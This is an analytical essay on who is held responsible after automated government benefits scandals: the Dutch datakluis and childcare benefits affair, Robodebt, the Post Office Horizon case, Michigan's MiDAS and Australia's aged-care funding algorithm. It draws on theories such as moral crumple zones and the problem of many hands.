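In April 2026 two state secretaries for finance, Eelco Eerenberg and Sandra Palmen, told parliament that both of its committees had worked without some of the evidence (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2026). The tax administration had a closed store of at least 64 million unsorted files, known as the *datakluis* (data vault), which nobody had searched for either inquiry. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of redress for parents, apologised for the gap. She was the lawyer whose 2017 memo had taken more than three years to reach parliament.

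The tax administration had set up the vault in 2019 because it was behind with deleting and archiving old data. It did not have time to decide which files the law required it to keep and which to destroy, so it moved them in bulk from shared drives to a place staff could not open. Ministers told parliament about this twice that year. The vault was a reasonable stopgap, provided someone later sorted the files, but the administration made little progress with that.

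Each time it moved a file to the vault, it left a small web page in the old folder with a reference to the new location. When Van Nispen's committee demanded documents in 2022, the search team looked for Word, PDF, Excel, PowerPoint and plain text files, because it expected those to contain the substance, and did not search web pages. The search therefore missed any memo in the vault, even if someone had originally saved it in the right folder.

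A member of staff noticed the problem and asked twice in June 2022 how the search would deal with the vault. The accounting firm BDO, which investigated for the ministry, found that staff had recorded such questions several times, but it found no answers and no lasting change to the search. BDO reported that the administration was then concentrating on meeting the committee's deadlines. Caseload pressure had by then affected the investigation of the scandal too, because there was too little time in 2022 to ask where the old files had gone after there had been too many to sort in 2019.

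Archivists rediscovered the vault in July 2025, when they noticed folder names that looked relevant. Palmen heard about it by telephone later that month, and she and her fellow state secretary at the time read a written briefing in August. By the end of the year, samples had confirmed that the vault held documents that should have gone to Van Nispen's committee. Parliament was not told until 15 April 2026. The state secretaries apologised for the delay and said they had wanted to be complete and careful. Waiting for the samples was understandable, but they could have told parliament in August 2025 that an unsearched archive existed and that they were checking it.

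By July 2026 the finance ministry had lowered its estimate of the data vault's contents to about 25 million files (Ministerie van Financiën, *Datakluis*, 2026). Around 19 million would be readable once indexed. Many others were inside compressed folders, and some had unusual formats or passwords. The number of relevant documents will almost certainly be far smaller, since the vault holds copies, private files and material from the whole tax administration, including customs.

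A separate store contains the mailboxes and network drives of 1,020 employees involved with benefits. Staff secured them as possible evidence within days of the ministry's report to prosecutors in May 2020. The prosecutors then declined to investigate, and few people knew the store existed because such stores were confidential. Van Nispen's committee never received anything from it. An inquiry into what individual officials knew and did would probably learn more from their email than from old shared folders.

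### Was the evidence hidden on purpose?

Deliberately withholding documents from a parliamentary inquiry is a crime under Dutch law, so whether anyone can be punished depends on intent. Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen wrote in August 2026 that they had no indication of intent. The vault's origins support them. The tax administration created it before either inquiry began, filled it indiscriminately and disclosed it to parliament, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide evidence. The web pages also give a plausible technical reason why the search missed so much.

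BDO's findings don't explain why nobody acted on the employee's questions. The person who received the questions may have been busy, may have assumed that a colleague would answer, or may have preferred not to know. The findings fit all three explanations, and only the correspondence and the testimony of the people involved could show which of them apply.

Some parents and business owners did not wait for that. In late August 2026 their lawyer, Merijn van Leeuwen, filed a criminal complaint on behalf of two organisations that represent hundreds of them, Nieuws.nl reported. He accuses officials of the finance ministry, the tax administration and the benefits office of withholding or embezzling evidence. The maximum sentence is four and a half years in prison.

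Opposition members wanted the ministry to file its own complaint. In a debate on 10 September, Jimmy Dijk, the leader of the Socialist Party, called for a criminal investigation into the obstruction of the parliamentary inquiry (Nieuws.nl, *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis*, 2026). Eerenberg refused to report his own officials while it remained uncertain whether anyone had acted deliberately (Nieuws.nl, *Eerenberg*, 2026), and called doing so an exceptionally heavy measure. His caution is fair to the officials but awkward, because establishing intent is the job of criminal investigators. The ministry had been willing to report suspicions about its own staff in 2020.

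That day, members also put forward a motion on how to weigh the follow-up inquiry's results in law as openly and carefully as possible (Tweede Kamer, *Motie van het lid Van Eijk c.s*, 2026).

### The inquiries into the vault

The ministry chose BDO because the firm had never done an investigation for the tax administration. After the treatment of Palmen's memo, members of parliament understandably still wanted to know how the final text of BDO's report had come about. In September the government let them read, in confidence, the drafts and the written comments BDO had received on them, according to 1848.nl's *Vertrouwelijke inzage versies BDO-rapport Datakluis* (2026).

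BDO recommended further research into staff warnings, similar closed stores and how the administration supplies information. The ministry accepted all of this and promised to have the research into warnings commissioned independently. That research is the most likely to show who received the questions in 2022 and what they did next.

A separate commission led by Senna Maatoug, a former member of parliament, is to assess the contents of the vault. The ministry planned for it to start by 1 October 2026 with three to five members. It will have access to everything it considers necessary, including confidential tax records, and may report directly to parliament. Its job is to find and assess documents, so it could supply evidence against officials but not discipline them.

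On 24 June 2026 the Council of State saw no reason to suspend a case so that someone could examine the files in the vault first. But on 30 September it ordered the minister to have the vault searched in another case, according to F-NEWS's *Niederlande*, a German news site. Two people had asked in 2021 whether the tax administration had listed them as possible fraudsters, and the minister had answered after searching only a known blacklist and similar systems. The court told him to decide again after searching every place where such signals might be stored. The ruling gives individuals a way to find out what the administration recorded about them without waiting for the commission.

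### Consequences by level

In the table, "none known" means no inquiry or court has published such a consequence. The ranks of most of the Australians who breached the Code are secret, so some may belong in a different row.

| Level | Political | Disciplinary | Criminal | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Australia: no resignation over Robodebt; the government had already lost office. Netherlands: Snel resigned in 2019 and the cabinet in 2021 | Australia: the Code does not cover ministers | Australia: the NACC cleared Morrison of corruption. Netherlands: no prosecution | None known |
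| Senior official | Not applicable | Australia: Campbell and Leon breached the Code but had left, so received no sanction. Netherlands: none known | Australia: corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson, no referral to prosecutors. Netherlands: no prosecution over the affair; complaint about the vault filed in August 2026 | None known |
| Middle manager | Not applicable | Australia: possibly among the four employees who received sanctions. Netherlands: none known | None known in Australia; the Dutch complaint could extend to this level | Australia: possibly a fine or lower pay |
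| Frontline worker | Not applicable | None known | None known | None known |
| State treasury | Not applicable | Not applicable | Netherlands: prosecutors cannot charge the State | Australia: about 587 million dollars in two settlements, plus refunds and costs. Netherlands: compensation for parents and several data protection fines |

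## Whether frontline workers take the blame

Neither Australia nor the Netherlands has announced a punishment for a frontline worker over its benefits scandal. This is a little surprising because, according to a well-known theory about automated systems, blame tends to fall on the person working closest to the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over the system. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thought this could happen by accident or on purpose.

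She built the idea on earlier research into lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, and illustrated it with two accidents. One was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened, jammed and let the cooling water drain away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days before. No instrument in the control room showed the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

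Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe, and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had left out the instrument that would have shown the operators their mistake.

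The other accident she discusses is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall they should have been able to correct. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them. Under American regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers control most of a modern flight.

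Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, and where the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. Elish infers this from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s after technicians typed commands quickly. People blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning.

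Her idea implies that when a benefits office's false demands come to light, ministers and newspapers will say that the system worked and an official failed to check. Compliance officers were in much the same position as the Three Mile Island operators. Craig Simpson knew something was wrong but had no authority to correct it. But Robodebt's false debts built up over years, in hundreds of thousands of letters, rather than in a single crash with one officer on duty. So we should probably expect officials to take less of the blame in a benefits scandal than pilots do after a crash.

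### Many hands and blame avoidance

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (2014, first published in 1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each official on causal and volitional grounds, roughly whether that person's conduct contributed to the harm and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

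In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that politicians and officials often arrange in advance for blame to fall on someone else. They can give an unpopular task to another body, adopt a fixed rule so that nobody appears to have used judgment, or make members of the public responsible for protecting themselves.

The three accounts lead to different expectations about who takes the blame for a benefits scandal. If Elish is right, blame should fall on the compliance officer. If the problem is many hands, blame should fall on nobody in particular, and if the problem is blame avoidance, it should fall on whoever is least able to pass it on.

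### Claimants were blamed before officials

Both governments first blamed the claimants. DHS made recipients disprove their debts, and the Dutch benefits office treated a large debt as evidence of bad faith. Hundreds of thousands of people had received demands for repayment by the time anyone asked which officials were at fault.

Elish's idea explains Robodebt better if we think of the welfare recipient as the operator. DHS had removed its officers from most of the online process, so the person closest to the software was the recipient, who typed in the figures and "confirmed" the annual income. When the result was wrong, the department could say that the recipient had agreed to it, as Mr S had. This reading stays close to Elish, who wrote about harm to users and consumers as well as workers.

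The formal findings came later and were mostly against senior people and institutions. In Australia they included the two corruption findings, and in the Netherlands the cabinet resigned. Frontline staff were harmed in ways that lists of sanctions don't include. They dealt with distressing phone calls, and Simpson and Colleen Taylor became disillusioned with their employer.

There may be exceptions. The ranks of the four sanctioned Australian employees are not public, so a compliance officer could be among them. The demotions suggest only that at least one of the four held a post above the lowest grades. The Dutch criminal complaint about missing documents could also implicate junior staff. And if a manager had declined to renew a labour-hire worker's contract, nobody would have announced it.

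So compliance officers did not become the moral crumple zone that a simple reading of Elish would suggest. Her account of the Therac-25 offers a reason. By the time of the Royal Commission, courts and lawyers had already identified averaging as the fault, and junior staff had obviously not invented it.

The problem of many hands fits the Dutch outcome better. The whole cabinet resigned and the treasury paid compensation, which are close to the two responses that Thompson criticised, and no inquiry established what each official had done. In Australia, the number of people involved slowed investigators, but they still reached findings on individuals. The corruption findings came 11 years after Mark Withnell misled his colleagues, a long delay if the aim is to influence how officials behave.

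Blame avoidance is harder to test, because the arrangements that moved blame onto recipients also saved money. DHS would have wanted recipients to find their own payslips even if it had never worried about blame. Conduct that saved no money is better evidence. DHS paid PwC in full and went without the written report, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. Both actions protected the scheme and the people in charge of it, but neither shows that anyone planned to let compliance officers take the blame.

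### Horizon, where the operators were the accused

In Britain, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people who had used a faulty computer system called Horizon. It was accounting software that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned Post Office. Its users included subpostmasters, who ran local branches, mostly as independent contractors. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible.

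The BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, and that only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts convictions at about 1,000, while Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, gives more than 700. The lower figure probably leaves out cases that other authorities prosecuted. Thousands more people lost money or their contracts over shortfalls that did not exist.

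Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry and published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He was satisfied that some "senior, and not-so-senior" employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Williams heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide, and thought there was a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 deaths.

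This is close to a pure case of a moral crumple zone, since the Post Office treated the machine as faultless and blamed the operator. But Elish's point about publicity seems too narrow, because this case did not begin with a highly publicised accident. Each shortfall looked like a problem at one branch, and most people outside the Post Office could not see the pattern. Operators can also take the blame when hardly anyone is watching, if their accuser holds most of the information about the machine.

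Horizon is weaker evidence about what happens to benefits officials, because subpostmasters were in effect both operators and claimants. Simpson processed demands for other people to pay money, whereas subpostmasters received such demands themselves. The kind of error was also different, since a Robodebt recipient with the right payslips could show that an average was wrong, but a subpostmaster could not inspect Fujitsu's software.

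The Post Office employees who most resembled compliance officers were probably the investigators who questioned subpostmasters about shortfalls. Williams singled out their behaviour and said people would have found the experience "troubling at best and harrowing at worst". Employees well below the executives have therefore been criticised in the Horizon affair, although criticism in a report is much milder than a prison sentence.

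Senior people may still face further consequences. The inquiry's remit includes what Post Office and Fujitsu executives knew and how government departments behaved as shareholder, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). But *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) said the other five volumes were still "some months away". British law requires Williams to warn anyone he intends to criticise and to consider their replies. By July 2026 he had sent these warnings for two of the five volumes. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reports the referral of the Post Office's former general counsel, who had led its court case against the subpostmasters and did not appear at the inquiry.

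The police investigation is slower. Rowe reported that in late 2026 detectives were concentrating on 15 suspects, 12 of whom they had interviewed under caution, and had more than 50 people of interest. Their commander had said he would need 210 investigators to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but he had 135. Even on his original timetable, prosecutors would receive the files about 28 years after the first wrongful convictions.

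Taxpayers are paying the Post Office compensation, as in Robodebt. By 30 September 2026 the British government had paid about 1.73 billion pounds to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The average of about 120,000 pounds each is far more than in the Robodebt settlements. The difference is reasonable given how many people lost their businesses or their liberty.

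### Suing individual officials in Michigan

In Michigan, people whom the MiDAS system had accused of fraud sued three contractors and 19 employees of the state's unemployment agency. American officials can often claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established.

The claimants won an important early ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. They alleged that MiDAS had sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, ended benefits as soon as it found fraud, and left people no real chance to respond before the state seized their tax refunds. The court had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true. It held that any reasonable official would have known that this violated the claimants' right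 to a fair procedure, even though a computer had set off the decision.

The case looked different once both sides had exchanged evidence. When the Sixth Circuit decided *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), only four claimants remained, and the trial judge had refused to approve a class action. All four had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them. The agency had sent them notices giving them 30 days to object, and it took money or refused new benefits months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful, so the court granted immunity to the two remaining officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey.

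The court did not decide whether the agency's questionnaires and notices had violated the constitution, or whether these two officials were responsible for the wording. One of the three judges partly dissented. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that the panel sharply criticised Michigan's use of the system but spared the agency's leaders a jury trial.

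The case shows how many people contributed to MiDAS. Clayton Tierney led the software project, and a team under Susan Easton drafted many of the forms. Geskey took over the policies and procedures group at around the time of the launch in October 2013. Moffett-Massey became director of the agency in April 2014, about six months after the launch. She was in charge for most of the period in which MiDAS decided fraud cases automatically, but she was not the director when her staff built it. Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, still faced claims in 2023. The trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, described them and their employees as having played key roles in developing and introducing the system.

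No caseworker was prosecuted over any of this, and the fully automated cases had no caseworker to prosecute. In MiDAS, as in Robodebt, the person most directly involved with the automated system was the one accused. MiDAS issued fraud findings against people who failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain answers on it.

### Whether frontline officials deserve to be excused

The case for excusing frontline officials is that they could do little. On Thompson's grounds, Simpson contributed causally to the harm because demands went out from his desk, but he is less responsible because his managers set the method and the pace. He also had no access to the legal advice that DSS received in 2014. In the Netherlands, the highest court for benefit disputes had approved all-or-nothing recovery, and it is unfair to expect a junior official to understand benefits law better than the judges did.

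Others argue that every public servant has a duty to act lawfully, and that a manager's instruction does not remove that duty. If officials can always excuse themselves by citing their instructions, an unlawful policy can pass through a whole department without anyone being obliged to refuse it. The frontline official may also be the last person to open the file before a demand goes out. Taylor did the same job as many others, saw the problem and objected in writing, so it was possible to do better than comply.

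Much of this disagreement depends on what the official knew. An officer who applied an average because a recipient had not replied may honestly have believed that the law allowed it. But an officer who demanded money despite evidence that there was no debt, such as a payslip, knew that the demand was false. According to Taylor, her colleagues were instructed to make such demands. It seems fair to excuse officers for misunderstanding the law on averages, but much less fair to excuse them for ignoring evidence they had.

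Blame is harder to assign when workers are exhausted. A burned-out Centrelink worker who knowingly let wrong decisions through cannot plead ignorance, but a department that wears its staff down to that point deserves most of the blame. The recipient still received a wrong decision from someone who knew it was wrong, and it is hard to defend a principle under which that is not regrettable.

Refusing to process a case may also achieve little immediately, because a manager can hand the file to a colleague. A written objection lasts longer. Taylor's email made it harder for Kathryn Campbell to say that nobody had told her, and Sandra Palmen's memo made it harder for the Dutch managers to say so. An official who cannot stop a false demand can still help by recording why it is false. Most people could meet this modest duty even under a volume target, provided that managers did not punish them for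 it.

No duty on frontline staff would have helped the many Robodebt recipients whose debts no official saw before the notice went out.

### What fear of blame does to checking

Suppose a department responds to a scandal by announcing that officers will be held personally responsible for wrong debts, but does not change their targets. The officer in the earlier invented example had 12 cases a day and time to check three properly.

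A frightened officer might now spend ten minutes on each case writing a note to justify the decision. The notes would take 120 minutes a day, cutting the officer's spare time from 270 minutes to 150 and the number of proper checks from three to two. If four of the 12 figures are wrong and the officer picks cases to check at random, the average number of errors caught falls from one a day to two-thirds. Over 220 working days, the officer would send out about 73 more wrong debts than before.

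A note is useful when it records details a later reviewer can check, such as which payslips the officer read or what the employer said on the phone. Writing it may also make the officer think. But a note that says only that the officer followed the procedure protects only the officer, and it is the quickest kind to write under a tight target.

Officers who fear punishment for wrong debts but not for missed ones may also start cancelling sound debts, as officials did in the invented Office C. They have a reason not to reopen cases they suspect they got wrong, too. Elish mentions that Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety expert, objected in 1974 to the label "pilot error" because it did not explain why an accident had happened. He wanted investigators to use more specific categories, such as an error induced by the aircraft's design. A benefits office could similarly record whether a wrong debt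 came from carelessness, missing evidence or an instruction. Managers would then learn from the mistake without pretending that the officer had no part in it.

Blaming managers instead gives the people who set the targets a reason to find out how many debts are wrong. But if managers are liable only for what they knew, they also have a reason not to ask. DHS staff already feared giving their superiors bad news, and such a rule would give those superiors more reason to welcome the silence. Making the treasury pay has a similar weakness, because the officials who promised the savings may have moved to other jobs before the money is due.

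In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson proposed a way to deal with this. After a failure, an independent investigation would identify both what individuals had done and what was wrong with the organisation's structure. The government would then name particular people as overseers, responsible for monitoring that structure and making changes. Overseers could not escape blame by saying that nobody had told them about a problem, because looking for problems would be their job.

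The proposal would give at least one person in a department like DHS a strong reason to re-examine a sample of debts every month. It would work only if that person had the power to stop the debts. An overseer who could only write reports while other managers kept the savings target and the averaging rule would be in much the same position as Simpson, but would be paid more and take more of the blame.

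## What was changed afterwards, and whether workloads were

None of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations limits how many cases an official must finish or sets a minimum time for reviewing each case. They deal mainly with the law, advice to ministers, government lawyers and outside scrutiny. The table sorts the most relevant recommendations by the part of the process they would change.

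| Part of the process | Recommendation | Government's reply, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law (15.1). The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (17.1) | Accepted |
| Transparency | Agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms (17.1) | Accepted |
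| Consultation with staff | Services Australia should consult frontline staff on new programs (13.1) and respond to their feedback (13.2). Senior executives should spend time in frontline roles (23.6) | 13.1 and 13.2 accepted; 23.6 accepted at least in principle |
| Outside audit | The government should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (17.2) | Accepted |
| Individual duties | Public servants should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations (21.1) | Accepted at least in principle |
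| Time per case | None. The nearest are more face-to-face help (13.3) and more social workers for recipients and staff (13.4) | Accepted in principle |

The replies come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The government rejected only the last item on the list, which would have opened more Cabinet documents to the public. It counted 56 recommendations because it treated that item as a closing observation.

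Commissioner Holmes had good reason to concentrate on the law, because even an officer with unlimited time would have had no right to demand a debt based on averaged income. But an agency could carry out all her recommendations and still give its officers 12 cases a day. She did recommend that the government properly resource the office that coordinates legal services across departments, and the government gave it 5.2 million dollars over the budget period. She made no similar recommendation for the officers who review debts.

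Some of the changes could reduce caseloads indirectly. Holmes recommended restoring the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which would keep old cases out of the queue. The government accepted this only in principle and promised to consider the options. She also recommended that compliance proposals document the assumptions behind their savings so that the Department of Finance could test them. Finance could then ask how many cases each officer would have to finish, though it is not required to.

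Better pay data may reduce workloads more than either of these. Most Australian employers now report wages through Single Touch Payroll, and Services Australia uses the reports to fill in recipients' earnings for them. If the person in the earlier example lost a job halfway through the year, a record of each payment would show that the wages had stopped, so there would be no mismatch for an officer to review.

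### Listening to staff

The government accepted the recommendation on staff feedback, noting that Services Australia already had various ways for staff to give it. Colleen Taylor had used several of them in 2016 and 2017. No manager was obliged to act on what she wrote, and neither Recommendation 13.1 nor 13.2 creates that obligation.

Dutch experience suggests that staff warnings can also be weakened before they reach the minister. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers from Van Nispen's committee, quotes an earlier parliamentary inquiry into the bodies that carry out Dutch policy. These bodies assess whether they can make a new law work before it takes effect. The inquiry found that a measure front-line staff had marked red or orange sometimes became greener as the assessment moved up the hierarchy. An agency might also call a measure workable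 on certain conditions, which were then overlooked. A department can therefore consult its staff sincerely and still give the minister the wrong answer, unless the minister also sees what the staff first wrote.

### The missing law on automated decisions

Under recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, the government had only to "consider" a legal framework and an audit body, so it could accept the recommendations without creating either. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports a speech by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, who said that by September 2026 the government had created neither. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government had asked the Attorney-General in July to develop a framework.

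Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's machine-written summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain decisions to the people affected, and ensure that a human could override high-risk systems. The Ombudsman could audit them, and the public could consult a register. These rules would have caught the lack of an override in aged care, but the summary mentions no rule on how much time the human must have.

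Chaney also argued for automation because it can handle routine decisions quickly and consistently and free public servants for complicated ones. That is possible only if the agency lets them spend the saved time on complicated cases, whereas Robodebt's budget counted that time as a financial saving.

Transparency has improved slowly. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so. Ten did not mention the subject. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be accurate, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but it would mislead readers.

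Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of significant decisions that computers make alone and those in which they play a substantial part. People will be able to learn that an official was involved, but not how much time the official had to decide.

Meanwhile, the government has proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. Its 2026 bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that this would automate decisions that normally depend on human judgment and make them harder to review. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) called for the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate.

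### Jobseekers' cancelled payments

Australian jobseekers must complete certain activities to keep their benefits. In 2022 parliament gave officials at Services Australia a new discretion. If someone had failed to meet an obligation and had no reasonable excuse, the official had to decide whether cancelling the payment was right in that person's circumstances. Nobody added this step to the computer system, which went on cancelling the payment as soon as the official had rejected the excuse.

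The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments to 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. He blamed both the software, for constraining the officials, and the officials, for never considering the question the law had assigned to them, iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports.

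Caseload pressure is a poor explanation here. The cancellations numbered about 360 a month nationwide. If an official had spent an hour on each, the work would have occupied two or three people full-time. The employment department, which was responsible for the law, had not intended the change to require new systems and processes. Staff also wrongly assumed that the part of the department drafting the law knew how the software worked. That was institutional deference, much like Elizabeth Bundy's assumption that someone had settled the legal doubts about Robodebt.

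Quality checks missed the error for more than a year, until outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It later accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, began reviewing each case and paying compensation, and promised not to resume automatic cancellations until the system complied with the law.

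### Aged-care assessors who cannot disagree

In November 2025 an algorithm began deciding how much home-care funding older Australians receive. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost someone 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

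Assessors cannot change the result even when they think it is clinically wrong, as Anderson confirmed in a report of 26 October 2026, which Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* summarises. Human "assessment delegates" formally decide each person's level but must use the method that the rules prescribe, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). So they are rubber-stamping the algorithm's result, however long they spend on the file.

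Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the comparison with Robodebt is imperfect because an assessor still visits the older person at home. That difference makes the ban on overriding the funding level harder to defend. A Robodebt officer often had no evidence with which to correct an average, but an aged-care assessor cannot correct the funding level even after watching the person struggle to stand up.

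The government defends itself by saying the old arrangements were worse. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, called them slow, inaccurate and very unfair in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026). A fixed algorithm does treat identical answers identically, while two assessors might treat them differently. If assessors could override it freely, families who argued well might get more than others.

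The algorithm's accuracy remains unclear. Anderson did not test it, and recommended an independent clinical evaluation. The article in Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had checked the funding levels, which experts had estimated, against the care people turned out to need. By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review had risen almost sixfold. These requests do not show how many results were wrong, but assessors with the power to override results might have prevented some of the disputes.

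The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing learned the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The timing means that the government made this choice after receiving Holmes's report, but it does not prove that the government wanted to save money.

The government has since offered several partial remedies. Assessors can reopen an assessment and amend the answers, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called a workaround. Letting assessors amend answers invites what was possible in Polish job centres, where an employee could pick an answer to obtain a better score. In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer wrong results to the department. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports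 that Anderson doubted this would be enough. Another review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

By early July 2026, the Senate had gone further and passed a bill to restore the override, despite opposition from the governing Labor Party, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The bill still had to pass the lower house at that point. In late November, a Senate committee was still calling for immediate changes to the law, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that ministers have promised the results of an independent review in the first half of 2027.

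If assessors regain the power to override, they will also need time to use it. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that in October 2025, just before the tool became mandatory, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. An assessor who rejects a result will presumably have to explain why while the next person waits. If that takes an extra hour, assessors may seldom override results.

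### What the Dutch inquiry wanted

The Dutch inquiry's recommendations dealt more with harsh law than with software. In its answers to the House, Van Nispen's committee said the government could rewrite the general law on administration to put people explicitly at its centre. It said officials and judges should more often use the exception for "urgent reasons", which lets them depart from a rule when the result would be cruel. It also said more varied teams should write laws to fit how people actually live, and agencies should recruit and promote officials who know they must keep the state within its own rules.

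An exception of this kind would have helped the family that owed 19,200 euros over a 200-euro shortfall. The committee had found cases where a wrong date of birth or a missing child's name led to full recovery. But an official has to look into someone's circumstances to find an urgent reason, and that takes longer than applying the rule. None of the measures in the committee's answer deals with time per case.

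The committee also wanted the government to replace the benefits system faster. In 2021, the outgoing cabinet had set out plans to abolish it, along with measures against discrimination and the use of nationality data. Depending on what replaces them, ending advance payments could reduce the workload more than extra staff would, because officials would have fewer benefits to recalculate and reclaim. The committee left it to the House to monitor progress. It did not investigate the compensation scheme, but remarked that the scheme was going badly and causing distrust.

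### Compensation as mass processing

When the Dutch cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the parents, it expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people eventually received compensation. Officials again had far more cases than anyone had planned for, this time under political pressure to pay compensation.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those parents had received 30,000 euros or more without good reason. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays NRC's findings, which are based on seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos. If the findings are right, these payments total at least 600 million euros.

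The dispute concerns parents who qualified for compensation because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a "stop letter", leaving them no chance to respond. The government treated this as evidence of bias. Officials warned from the start that the authority had sent letters to many of these parents. A register recorded the correspondence, but successive state secretaries did not let compensation staff use it. In 2026 government auditors concluded that there was no doubt about the register's accuracy.

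The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It replied that it could not say how many parents it had wrongly paid without reassessing every file. It said there had been a "widely shared assumption" that the register was incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter.

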